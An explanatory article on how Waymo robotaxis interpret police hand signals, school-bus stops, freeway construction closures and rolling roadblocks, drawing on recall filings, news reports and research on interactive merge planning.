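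If both accounts concern the same crash, it also shows how much an officer's orders to different roads depend on one another. The officer who sent the passenger car into the junction could reasonably expect the traffic that police had stopped to stay put. The robotaxi's plan depended on the junction looking clear, but the passenger car could cross safely only if the robotaxi waited. The robotaxi's collision avoidance worked to some extent, since it slowed down, but by then it was already in the junction.

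It isn't clear from the published accounts how the software lost the command. The ADS may have stored it with the officer's track, the running record of the officer's position. Tracking systems often discard a track when the person stays out of view for too long, and any command stored with it would be lost too. Storing the command with the intersection would avoid this, because the car is still at the same intersection when a passing lorry hides the officer.

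A longer memory can also leave the car stuck. If the officers leave while a bus hides them, a car that accepts only a "go" signal from the same officer will never get one. It needs to recognise other grounds for moving, such as a signal from a second officer, or working traffic lights that drivers on every road have begun to follow again. If it finds none after a reasonable time, it can ask a remote specialist. It is hard to decide how long the car should wait, because leaving too early can cause a collision and leaving too late blocks the road.

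Waymo began sending out its fix in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

A single known collision in a fleet of thousands of cars suggests that the error seldom causes harm. It is weaker evidence that the error is rare, because a car that fails to retain an officer's command won't hit anything if the junction is empty.

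### When another rule overrides a command

A stopped school bus's signal is simpler than an officer's. The red lights and stop arm are standard equipment, their meaning doesn't depend on the driver's body language, and they normally stay active until the children are safely across the road or on board. Waymo's cars also set off too early around school buses, but for a different reason.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding to a stopped bus, its automated driving system could determine that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

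The feature was not new, but the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicted the behaviour of other road users. The changes caused the ADS to wrongly determine that it was in the way. They therefore affected whether the car obeyed a stop command, although bus detection was not at fault. Tests of gesture recognition would not reveal such a fault.

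Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over not impeding other vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

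Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district police had video of a violation after those updates, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*. The video, from 1 December, showed a Waymo car passing a bus while students were boarding. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

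One such video shows that the update hadn't eliminated the behaviour, but it can't refute a claim about average performance, since human drivers pass stopped buses too. More incidents followed in January 2026, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining those in Austin. A remote specialist's mistake led to at least one of the school-bus violations, so the ADS was not the only source of error.

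On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents reported in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

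Most of the incidents came after the update, but less than two months separate the first known case from the end of the update, while the period after it is much longer and Waymo's fleet was growing. Even a considerable improvement could therefore leave more incidents after the fix than before it. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a more useful figure. NHTSA seems to have recognized this early on, since its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus.

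Waymo's reply to the query has a similar weakness. The company says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools close for much of the summer. The evidence indicates that the November 2025 update did not end the violations, but until the number of encounters is public, nobody outside Waymo and the regulator can tell how much it reduced them.

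The bus and officer cases need different fixes. Engineers need to improve the car's memory if it fails to retain an order, but if it retains the order and gives another aim priority, they need to improve how it ranks its aims. They also have to recheck that ranking whenever they change the predictions that feed into it.

### The raised hand beside the van

The driver who has stopped beside the robotaxi is harder to read than most of the pedestrians in these experiments. If the robotaxi is parked at the right-hand kerb of an American street, the other driver sits on the far side of their car, and the robotaxi's cameras must capture them across the passenger seat, through a window that may reflect the sky. The door hides the driver's hips, so the torso measurement that Mahdi and colleagues use would fail. The system can use only the driver's head, shoulders and perhaps one arm.

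Even if the system still locates a hand at head height, a classifier like the one in their experiment would have trouble telling thanks from "stop". The car door would also hide some or all of the arm swing that the classifier had learned as "go". A driver offering the gap would have to signal higher up, where the movement may look more like a different gesture. A classifier trained on pedestrians could therefore misread a driver's gesture with high confidence.

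The robotaxi also can't be sure whom the driver is addressing, even if the driver's face is visible and turned towards it, because a pedestrian behind the van could be standing in nearly the same direction.

An ordinary driver can give up their own priority but clearly has no authority to order the robotaxi into the lane, so even an unmistakable "go ahead" would not require it to move. The raised hand gives the planner another piece of evidence but no new constraint, and both its meaning and whom it is meant for are uncertain.

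## How a robotaxi recognises closed lanes, roadworks and police roadblocks

Road crews and police often direct traffic with a row of cones, a sign at a ramp or a patrol car weaving across a freeway instead of hand signals. These can take priority over the painted lanes, just as an officer's raised hand takes priority over a green light. A robotaxi has to notice the change even if its map was correct the day before.

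### Noticing that the map is out of date

The ADS locates the car by comparing sensor data with a map, and this comparison can also reveal that the road has changed. When the estimate of the car's position is slightly off, the kerbs, signs and lane lines all appear shifted by the same amount. If the kerbs and bridges line up with the map but objects stand in a lane that should be clear, the road has probably changed. The ADS then has to work out from the sensor data which lanes are open.

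A new map would soon be out of date, because conditions in a work zone change from day to day and sometimes from hour to hour (Spider's Web, *Autonomiczne auta miały być przyszłością. Pokonały je pachołki*, 2026). Advance notice helps more, because a company can then route its cars around a planned closure. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, says in Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life* that the agencies managing construction projects are already working to feed information into data exchanges that connect to vehicles. But a crew may start late or close a different lane from the one it announced, and emergency closures come without notice, so the car still has to recognise closed lanes for itself.

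### Why a row of cones is ambiguous

A cone can mean different things, and most of the other clues are ambiguous too. Spider's Web explains that the car has to distinguish an object on the shoulder from a lane closure and work out whether a sign applies to its own lane and direction.

| Clue | Meaning if the car's lane is closed | Meaning if it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Cones along the lane line | The work area begins on this side of them | The work area is on the other side |
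| "Closed" sign near a ramp | The sign applies to this ramp | The sign applies to another ramp, or the crew forgot to remove it |
| Lorry with flashing lights | It is protecting workers in the lane | It has broken down on the shoulder |
| No cars in the lane ahead | Drivers have moved out of it | Traffic is light |

Crews usually set cones diagonally across the lane at the start of a closure, which makes it fairly clear which lane is closed. Further along, the cones run parallel to the traffic and could be closing the lane on either side. A car that joins from a ramp may never pass the diagonal cones. The cones are also far enough apart for a car to drive between them, and the closed lane may look unusually good to drive in because it has no traffic.

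No single clue proves that a lane is closed, so the ADS has to combine several. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the odds that a stretch of lane is closed are 1 to 1,000. Cones along the line are 20 times as likely beside a closed lane as beside an open one, and a stationary work lorry and an empty lane ahead are each 10 times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds by all three figures gives 2,000 to 1,000, or a probability of about 67% that the lane is closed. If a bend still hides the lorry, the odds are only 200 to 1,000, or about 17%.

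The calculation is oversimplified because it treats the clues as independent, when crews who put out cones tend to bring lorries as well. A neural network would also learn from recorded driving how to weigh the clues, instead of using numbers someone chose. Still, the example shows why a car may detect every cone and yet treat the lane as probably open.

### How another goal can outweigh the cones

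The planner has to act on this uncertain judgement while pursuing other goals, such as keeping its distance from a lorry that is drifting towards the car. One common way to design a planner is to give each possible path a cost and choose the cheapest. In a simple version, the car moves into the doubtful lane if

p × C < H

where p is the probability that the lane is closed, C is the cost of entering a closed lane, and H is the cost of staying put, including the danger from the lorry. Let C be 100 and H be 20. At a probability of 17%, the expected cost of moving over is 17, so the car moves over. At 67% it is 67, and the car stays where it is.

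Engineers could correct the mistake by improving recognition, which would raise p because the system would treat the same cones as stronger evidence of a closure. Or they could raise C, the penalty for entering a closed lane. If C were 200, the car would stay out even at 17%, since the expected penalty would be about 33. But if C is too high, a car may brake hard on a fast road because of a few cones on the shoulder.

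Stopping on a freeway is also dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that a routing error sent onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, although it wasn't qualified for freeways. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. There is therefore a sound reason to design a planner to avoid stopping or braking sharply on a freeway, but the same preference can lead the car to drive past a warning.

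Waymo's flood recall in May 2026 involved a similar weakness. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

### The thirteen cases behind recall 26E035

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation ADS, all capable of driverless freeway travel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of two groups of cases.

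The first group of cases occurred in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. Waymo attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It doesn't break down the seven cases by cause. Engineers would correct the first error by changing C and the second by changing p.

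Elliot Slade was probably in one of those seven cars. By his account, relayed by Attack of the Fanboy, the robotaxi tried to merge into other lanes on Highway 101, then steered through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car gave chase, with officers shouting "Stop Waymo", before the robotaxi left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. The merge may have failed because the planner treated the surrounding traffic as the greater hazard, but a passenger's account can't confirm that. The acceleration is easier to explain, because an ADS that had not recognised the closure would have had an empty freeway lane ahead and the normal speed limit on its map.

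Waymo stopped freeway service the next day. It said at the time that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Seven failures in 10,000 would be 0.07%. However, most of the 10,000 may be on city streets, where the cars do most of their driving, so the failure rate on freeways could be much higher.

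The cases also came in clusters, which an average doesn't show. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake if they meet the same cones under similar conditions, whereas a human driver may well read correctly a closure that the previous driver misread. As a result, all the robotaxis that pass through one work zone in a night can misread the closure.

Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo released software that improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance if a car entered a freeway work zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but public rides returned only on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)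 reported.

### The cases that followed, and the freeway ban

The problem continued after the new software was introduced. Recall 26E086, which Waymo filed in November, covers eight cases in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* notes that the last three cases came three days after the company had restricted where its cars could drive to reduce this risk.

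The eleven cases occurred within 40 days, and the thirteen in spring within 38. As with the school buses, this is only a rough sign that performance barely improved, because the comparison doesn't account for how many freeway work zones the cars passed in each period.

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, thinks Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end AI, according to Clubic's summary of his interview with The Verge. A system that learns from examples can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unfamiliar setting. This explanation is plausible, since wide enough gaps between objects are usually safe to drive through. But Waymo doesn't attribute the errors to that design in its June filing, and a modular planner with badly chosen penalties could make the same mistake.

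On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It cited two events in particular. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV's view is that these happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May.

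*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept for three cars that entered the same closure on the same day. The absence of collisions supports the company better, since it suggests that the cars still avoided obstacles inside the work zones. But workers in a closed lane may step out from behind a lorry without looking, because they expect no traffic there.

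On the day of the ban, Waymo also paused commercial freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies, and in particular that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

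Both the ban and the pause were still in place on 30 November, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy for closed lanes. The Verge's transportation editor, Andrew Hawkins, had suggested a week earlier, in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), that a fix for these problems had already gone out to the fleet, but the update Waymo had finished, under recall 26E087, was for officers' hand signals.

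### The rolling roadblock

In the incident on Interstate 280, the highway patrol was running a rolling roadblock without cones, which Californians also call a traffic break. Hogan explains that one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, in which crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Sometimes the patrol only wants to slow drivers before they reach an accident.

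In a traffic break, the flashing lights identify the police, but the patrol car's movement signals drivers to stay behind. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed back because an officer swerving in front of him with lights on clearly didn't want him to pass.

The Waymo car tried to get past. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, and Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of it to force it to slow down. Hawkins says the car also failed to detect an officer's hand motions. Even if he is right, the weaving alone should have kept it from trying to pass.

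It isn't publicly known why the software chose to overtake, but it probably treated the patrol car like any other slow vehicle, which a car normally passes when there is a free lane. A weaving patrol car leaves most lanes empty at any given moment, so a planner that checks only for free space will keep finding some. To recognise the roadblock, the system has to track the patrol car for several seconds and interpret its side-to-side sweeps as one action that closes every lane.

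The planner would then need a limit that moves with the police, such as a line behind the patrol car that the robotaxi may not cross in any lane or on the shoulder. Like an officer's "stop" at a junction, the limit has to stay in force after the movement that signalled it ends, or the robotaxi would try to overtake on every sweep. It should end only when the patrol car leaves the freeway or clearly lets traffic through.

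Waymo's June update improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, according to NHTSA's recall report. A rolling roadblock can happen on a freeway with no construction, so this improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280.

### Errors that produce no request for help

In a standoff, a robotaxi waits when it could perhaps go. This mistake wastes time, but it is easy to detect because the car stands still. After a minute without movement, for example, the software can ask for advice.

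The cars that entered closed lanes made the opposite mistake by continuing when they should have stopped, turned away or asked for help. Their planners may have detected no problem. Hawkins describes Waymo's remote staff as weighing in "at the vehicle's request". If the ADS has classified a closed lane as open with high confidence, the lane doesn't trigger a request, so the person who could have corrected the error never sees it.

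Asking for advice more often would only partly help. If Waymo's cars did so at every construction zone, the company's figure of 10,000 zones a day would mean an average of about seven requests a minute. Having a car ask at a lower level of uncertainty would help in some cases where it had detected the cones but prioritised another hazard. It wouldn't help if the car had missed the closure altogether.

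Late advice is less useful at higher speeds. The distance a car needs to stop is v² / 2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 82 metres from 70 mph. At 70 mph, it also travels 31 metres for every second it waits for an answer. On a city street it can usually stop and wait, but on a freeway waiting may be dangerous, as the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge showed.

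SFist reports that a second video Slade posted showed a remote operator taking over before his car entered the work zone. Waymo doesn't mention this in its recall account, and a passenger could easily mistake remote advice for remote driving. If the report is correct, contact with a remote person didn't prevent the error.

The June changes allowed more remote assistance once a car had entered a freeway work zone, but something still has to detect that the car is in one. A check that doesn't depend on how the car interprets the scene could do this, for example by comparing the car's position with a list of planned closures and alerting a remote specialist if the car is inside one. Such a check might have detected the six cars in Phoenix, where the construction zones were planned in advance. It would not have helped on Interstate 280 unless the police had told Waymo about the roadblock as they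 set it up.

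## How a robotaxi decides whether to wait or go in a merge standoff

The robotaxi behind the van sees only a stationary car and an ambiguous hand gesture. To decide whether to wait or merge, it has to predict what the driver will do next, which depends partly on what the robotaxi does first.

### Predicting several futures

A single forecast of what the other driver will do is a poor basis for a merge. If the driver is equally likely to stay put or to set off at 4 metres per second, the average forecast is 2 metres per second, which the driver will almost certainly not do. Prediction modules therefore usually output several paths for each road user, each with a probability. The planner checks its own candidate paths against all of them, because even an unlikely path matters if it ends in a collision.

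The probabilities change with the robotaxi's plan. The driver will probably lose patience and leave if the robotaxi stays behind the van, but will probably stay put to avoid being hit if it pulls out. A traditional ADS uses a design called predict-then-plan, in which the prediction module runs before the planner has chosen a path. The module therefore supplies one set of probabilities for both cases. If it gives the driver a 30% chance of setting off, the planner treats pulling out as a 30% chance of a conflict, even though most drivers would hold back once they saw the robotaxi moving.

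A planner can avoid this by using a separate forecast for each path it is considering, but this creates a different risk. If the forecasting model has learned that drivers usually brake for a merging car, it may predict that this driver will brake too, and the robotaxi may then pull out in front of someone who doesn't.

### The freezing robot problem

Researchers studying robots that move through crowds first described what happens when a planner ignores other people's reactions. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called it the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

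This happens because the planner predicts each pedestrian's movement separately. It calculates a region where each person might be, and the region grows as it forecasts further ahead. In a busy room, the regions soon overlap and leave no free path. More accurate forecasts seem like the obvious solution because they would shrink the regions.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that forecasting each person's path separately isn't enough to get a robot through a crowd. Even if every forecast were perfect, a group walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap. The group would probably open up to let the robot through, but separate forecasts don't account for this.

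Trautman's solution was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together, and to give more probability to combinations in which everyone makes a little room. He tested it over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy hours. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative version. The cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot remotely in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. Too much caution could also be unsafe. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

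The robotaxi could freeze behind the van for the same reason. A stationary driver may set off at any moment, so a separate forecast never shows the space in front of their car as certainly free. After that driver leaves, the robotaxi faces the same problem with the next one.

Still, mistakes are less serious in a dining hall than on a road. A slow robot that wrongly expects a diner to step aside will probably cause only a bump, and nobody in the hall has legal priority. A robotaxi can't assume that the driver beside it will cooperate, so it has to estimate whether they will.

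### Estimating how cooperative a driver is

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) combines game theory with a measure from social psychology. Its planner assumes that each driver chooses the best path given what the others do. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of paths in which no driver could gain by changing only their own. The robotaxi plans to follow its own path from that set and uses the remaining paths to predict what the other drivers will do.

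What counts as best depends on how much a driver cares about others. The researchers represent this with an angle φ, known as social value orientation:

utility = cos(φ) × reward to self + sin(φ) × reward to other

At 0° the driver is purely selfish, at 45° they weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they consider only the other person's. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. As an invented example, suppose the driver loses 1 point by letting the robotaxi in and the robotaxi gains 3. A selfish driver's utility from yielding is −1, so they keep the gap closed. At 45° it is 0.71 × (−1 + 3), or about 1.4, so they yield. The driver becomes willing to yield at about 18°.

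The planner can't observe the angle directly, so it predicts a path for each of several candidate angles, compares these paths with the driver's movements, and gives more weight to the angles that fit best. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on recordings of 92 merges by human drivers on US Highway 101. Their baseline was a model in which drivers don't respond to one another. Treating the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the baseline's prediction error by 5%, giving each driver the fixed angle that fitted best reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%.

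The angle has to be updated, which suggests that it measures a driver's current behaviour as much as their personality. In one merge, a driver at first kept the gap closed and appeared selfish. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimate became more cooperative. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed the gap and the estimate returned to selfish. Merging drivers in the study were also more competitive than those already in the lane.

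The method relies on movement, so it is harder to use beside the van, where the driver has stopped. A selfish driver looks much like a generous one when neither is moving. Schwarting and colleagues note that the estimate becomes reliable only when the two cars strongly affect each other.

Other researchers include uncertainty about a driver's intentions in the planning itself. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) describes earlier work that uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the planner assigns probabilities to facts it can't observe, such as whether a driver intends to yield, and updates them as it gets new data. It also considers what each possible action would reveal about them. The number of action and observation sequences grows so quickly that practical planners have to approximate the solution.

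The model in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) has two sets of hidden values, one for the driver's own goals and one for how cooperative the driver is. Separating them is useful because a driver who leaves a gap may be generous or simply in no hurry.

A planner can also use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. *RACE-SM* (2024) uses this method to train a car to merge from an on-ramp. The reward includes social value orientation, so the training can take account of the other driver's interests as well as the car's own.

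Learned planners can still freeze. *L2B* (2020) notes that earlier learned planners for robots in crowds could get trapped, and proposes letting the robot address pedestrians to clear a path. A planner may learn to wait too often if its reward penalises collisions heavily and waiting only slightly.

### The standoff as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head for the same space, and each prefers that the other give way. The table shows invented payoffs for the robotaxi.

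| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi goes | −100 (collision) | +1 (it gets past the van) |
| Robotaxi waits | 0 (the driver clears the way) | −1 (both stay stuck) |

Let q be the probability that the driver goes. The expected payoffs are:

going: −100q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 101q

waiting: 0 × q − 1 × (1 − q) = q − 1

Going is better when 1 − 101q is greater than q − 1, which means q must be below 1/51, or about 0.020. The robotaxi should therefore merge only if it is more than 98% sure that the driver will stay put.

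The game has two stable outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice. Either the robotaxi goes and the driver waits, or the driver goes and the robotaxi waits. Both outcomes would clear the road, but the two sides have to settle on the same one. Traffic law normally decides which by giving priority to the driver already in the lane, but this driver has stopped without making clear whether they are yielding.

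The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. If the driver has the same payoffs as the robotaxi, each goes with probability 1/51 and waits with probability 50/51. Both then wait with probability (50/51)², or about 96%. If they repeated the game every three seconds, the standoff would last about 77 seconds on average, with about a 1% chance of ending in a collision because both went at once.

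No company could accept a 1% chance of a collision in every standoff. Raising the penalty for a collision to 1,000 reduces that chance to about 0.1%, but the average standoff then lasts more than 12 minutes. Changing the penalty can reduce collisions or delay, but not both. Reducing both requires some signal between the two sides that shows who will go first.

Real merges are also less abrupt than the game. A car that starts slowly can stop again, and the other driver has time to react. Besides going or waiting, the robotaxi can therefore move a little and see what happens.

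### Edging forward

Suppose the ADS considers three possible explanations for the stopped car: the driver is yielding to the robotaxi, is about to go, or has parked, for example to drop somebody off. Based on similar situations in its recorded driving, the ADS starts with probabilities of 0.5 for yielding, 0.2 for about to go and 0.3 for parked. All numbers in this example are invented. The raised hand could fit any of the three explanations, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

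The driver then stays at rest for three seconds. A yielding driver would do this with probability 0.8, and a driver about to go would do it with probability only 0.1. The probability is 0.6 for a parked driver, who might roll forward to a better spot.

The ADS uses Bayes' rule to combine the starting probabilities with this new evidence. It multiplies each starting probability by how likely the observation would be if that explanation were true, which gives 0.40, 0.18 and 0.02. It then divides each result by their total, 0.60. The probability that the driver is about to go falls to 0.02 / 0.60, or about 0.033. That is still above the threshold of 0.020, so the robotaxi should not merge yet.

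A second three-second wait is weaker evidence than the first, because the driver may be standing still only because the robotaxi is. A driver who wants to go but isn't sure what the robotaxi will do could sit there much longer. If the ADS applied the same likelihoods again, the probability would fall to about 0.005, which is too low. A driver who was yielding may also give up and leave during the longer wait.

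So the robotaxi edges towards the lane line, showing its intention while staying out of the other car's path. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs only about 17 centimetres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the ADS reacts. A driver who is yielding or parked would stay still with a probability of 0.9, but one who is about to go would do so with a probability of only 0.2, and would otherwise creep forward to claim the space.

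| | Yielding | Parked | About to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After three seconds at rest | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
| If the driver then stays still as the robotaxi edges forward | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.008 |
| If the driver creeps forward instead | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

If the other driver stays still, the probability that they are about to go falls to 0.8% and the robotaxi merges. If they creep forward, that probability rises to 22% and the robotaxi waits. Yielding is still the most likely explanation after a creep, at 54%, but a planner that acted only on the most likely explanation would merge despite a 22% risk of a collision.

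Edging forward is worthwhile because its result can change the decision. Before moving, the ADS can calculate an 88% chance that the driver will stay still. With the payoffs from the game of chicken, edging and then choosing the better action has an average payoff of 0.11, compared with −0.97 for waiting. This assumes that edging itself doesn't lower the payoff.

However, the result is sensitive to the likelihoods. Suppose a driver who is about to go stays still 60% of the time when the robotaxi edges forward, instead of 20%, perhaps because many such drivers hesitate at first. The probability after seeing no movement is then 0.022, just above the threshold, so the robotaxi should wait. A company would have to estimate how often these drivers stay still from recordings of drivers who stop beside a waiting car, and it may have few such recordings. The research on human drivers also showed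 that creeping forward is an ambiguous signal, so the driver and the robotaxi may misread each other's movements.

### Simulations of planners that edge forward

Researchers call such a movement active probing. Recent simulations suggest it can make merges faster and more reliable, although the simulated drivers are easier to deal with than real ones.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes a planner that uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of another driver's possible intentions, such as yielding, driving neutrally or driving aggressively. Each intention covers several kinds of movement, so a yielding driver may slow gradually or brake suddenly. The planner favours actions that should reduce entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread across these possibilities.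 It also tries to steer the encounter towards cooperation and limits how bad the worst outcomes are on average.

In 500 simulated lane merges, the planner succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for three earlier methods. It merged in an average of 2.03 seconds, while the others took 4.72 to 6.80. It also left a smaller gap to the other vehicle, 7.60 metres compared with 8.10 to 9.84, which the researchers describe as a deliberate choice to favour efficiency.

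Those results probably overstate how well the method would work with real drivers. The simulated drivers reacted predictably to the car's probing, so a probe was more informative than it would be with a distracted or confused person. Even with this advantage, the planner sometimes failed in dense, very fast traffic, where it had little room to probe. It could misjudge an aggressive driver and commit to an unsafe path, and some of these runs ended in crashes.

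Reducing entropy isn't an ideal goal for probing either. In the van example, much of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the driver is yielding or parked, which hardly matters because the gap is safe in both cases. Edging forward would probably show whether the robotaxi can merge, but it reduces the expected entropy only from 0.74 to 0.70. A planner that tried only to reduce entropy could therefore undervalue a useful probe, or make one that had no bearing on its decision.

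Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, link the safety margin to how much the planner has learned. They put the driver's character on a scale from cooperative to aggressive and define the clarity of the estimate as

β = 1 / (1 + σ²)

where σ² is the variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. At a variance of 1, clarity is 0.5. At 0.25 it is 0.8. The required safety margin is a fixed minimum plus an amount proportional to σ², so the car keeps more distance from a driver it can't yet judge. The planner also has a penalty for low clarity, which encourages it to probe. As the estimate improves, the extra margin and the penalty both shrink, and the car moves from probing to merging without a separate rule for when to switch.

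The researchers also tested simpler versions of the planner in 2,880 simulations of merges and intersections.

| Version of the planner | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Keeps a fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probes, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Probes and adapts the margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

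The car was fastest when it ignored uncertainty, but it also had by far the most collisions. The full planner had the highest success rate, but using a fixed margin was safest. Over 250 attempts, the full planner would complete about 15 more manoeuvres than the fixed margin and save less than ten minutes in total, but it would have about one more collision. On a real street, those gains would not justify the extra collision. But the simulations included deliberately difficult conditions, such as poor sensor data, so their collision rates are weak evidence of how often a robotaxi would crash.

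In a separate set of 500 lane merges, the full planner succeeded in 94.6% and collided in 1.2%. The best competing method succeeded in 92.6% and collided in 1.4%. The difference of one collision, six against seven, is too small to show that either is safer. The full planner's listed solver time was 0.32 seconds, longer than the simulation's 0.1-second steps, and Wang and colleagues say that real-time control needs further work. They tested only two vehicles at a time and assumed that the driver's character stayed the same, although the driver in the highway recordings first closed a gap and then opened it.

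The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) generates many slightly different paths for the car and groups similar ones together. For a representative path from each group, a learned model predicts several possible responses by the surrounding drivers, one small step at a time, and weights them by how likely they are. The planner adds up the expected penalties, including those for collision risk, and blends the candidate paths, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalties. It carries out only the first step of the resulting plan before starting again.

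This planner probes when doing so lowers the expected cost, though gathering information is not an explicit goal. If a firmer path is likely to prompt a clear response, the model's forecasts narrow and the estimated collision risk falls.

The planner completed 75% of merges into an adjacent lane, compared with 37.5% for a predict-then-plan version. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, it deadlocked in 5% of runs, compared with 10% to 30% for the alternatives. These tests were very small, with only 20 reported runs per scenario, so 5% is a single run. Some merge runs may also be missing from the calculation, because 37.5% of 20 is not a whole number, while the two merge rates would fit 12 and 6 successes out of 16.

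The on-ramp test shows that accounting for other drivers' reactions can make a planner more dangerous if it treats a likely reaction as a dependable one. The full planner had no collisions in 20 runs, and predict-then-plan had a collision rate of 10%. Three versions that accounted for the car's own plan but handled uncertainty more crudely did worse, at 15% to 25%. Their forecasts were too optimistic about whether approaching drivers would give way.

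These simulations support the idea that a small, reversible movement can provide useful information, and they show that a planner should check the response to that movement before it commits to the merge. None of them shows how a robotaxi company's planner would perform beside a real driver.

### How assertive a robotaxi should be

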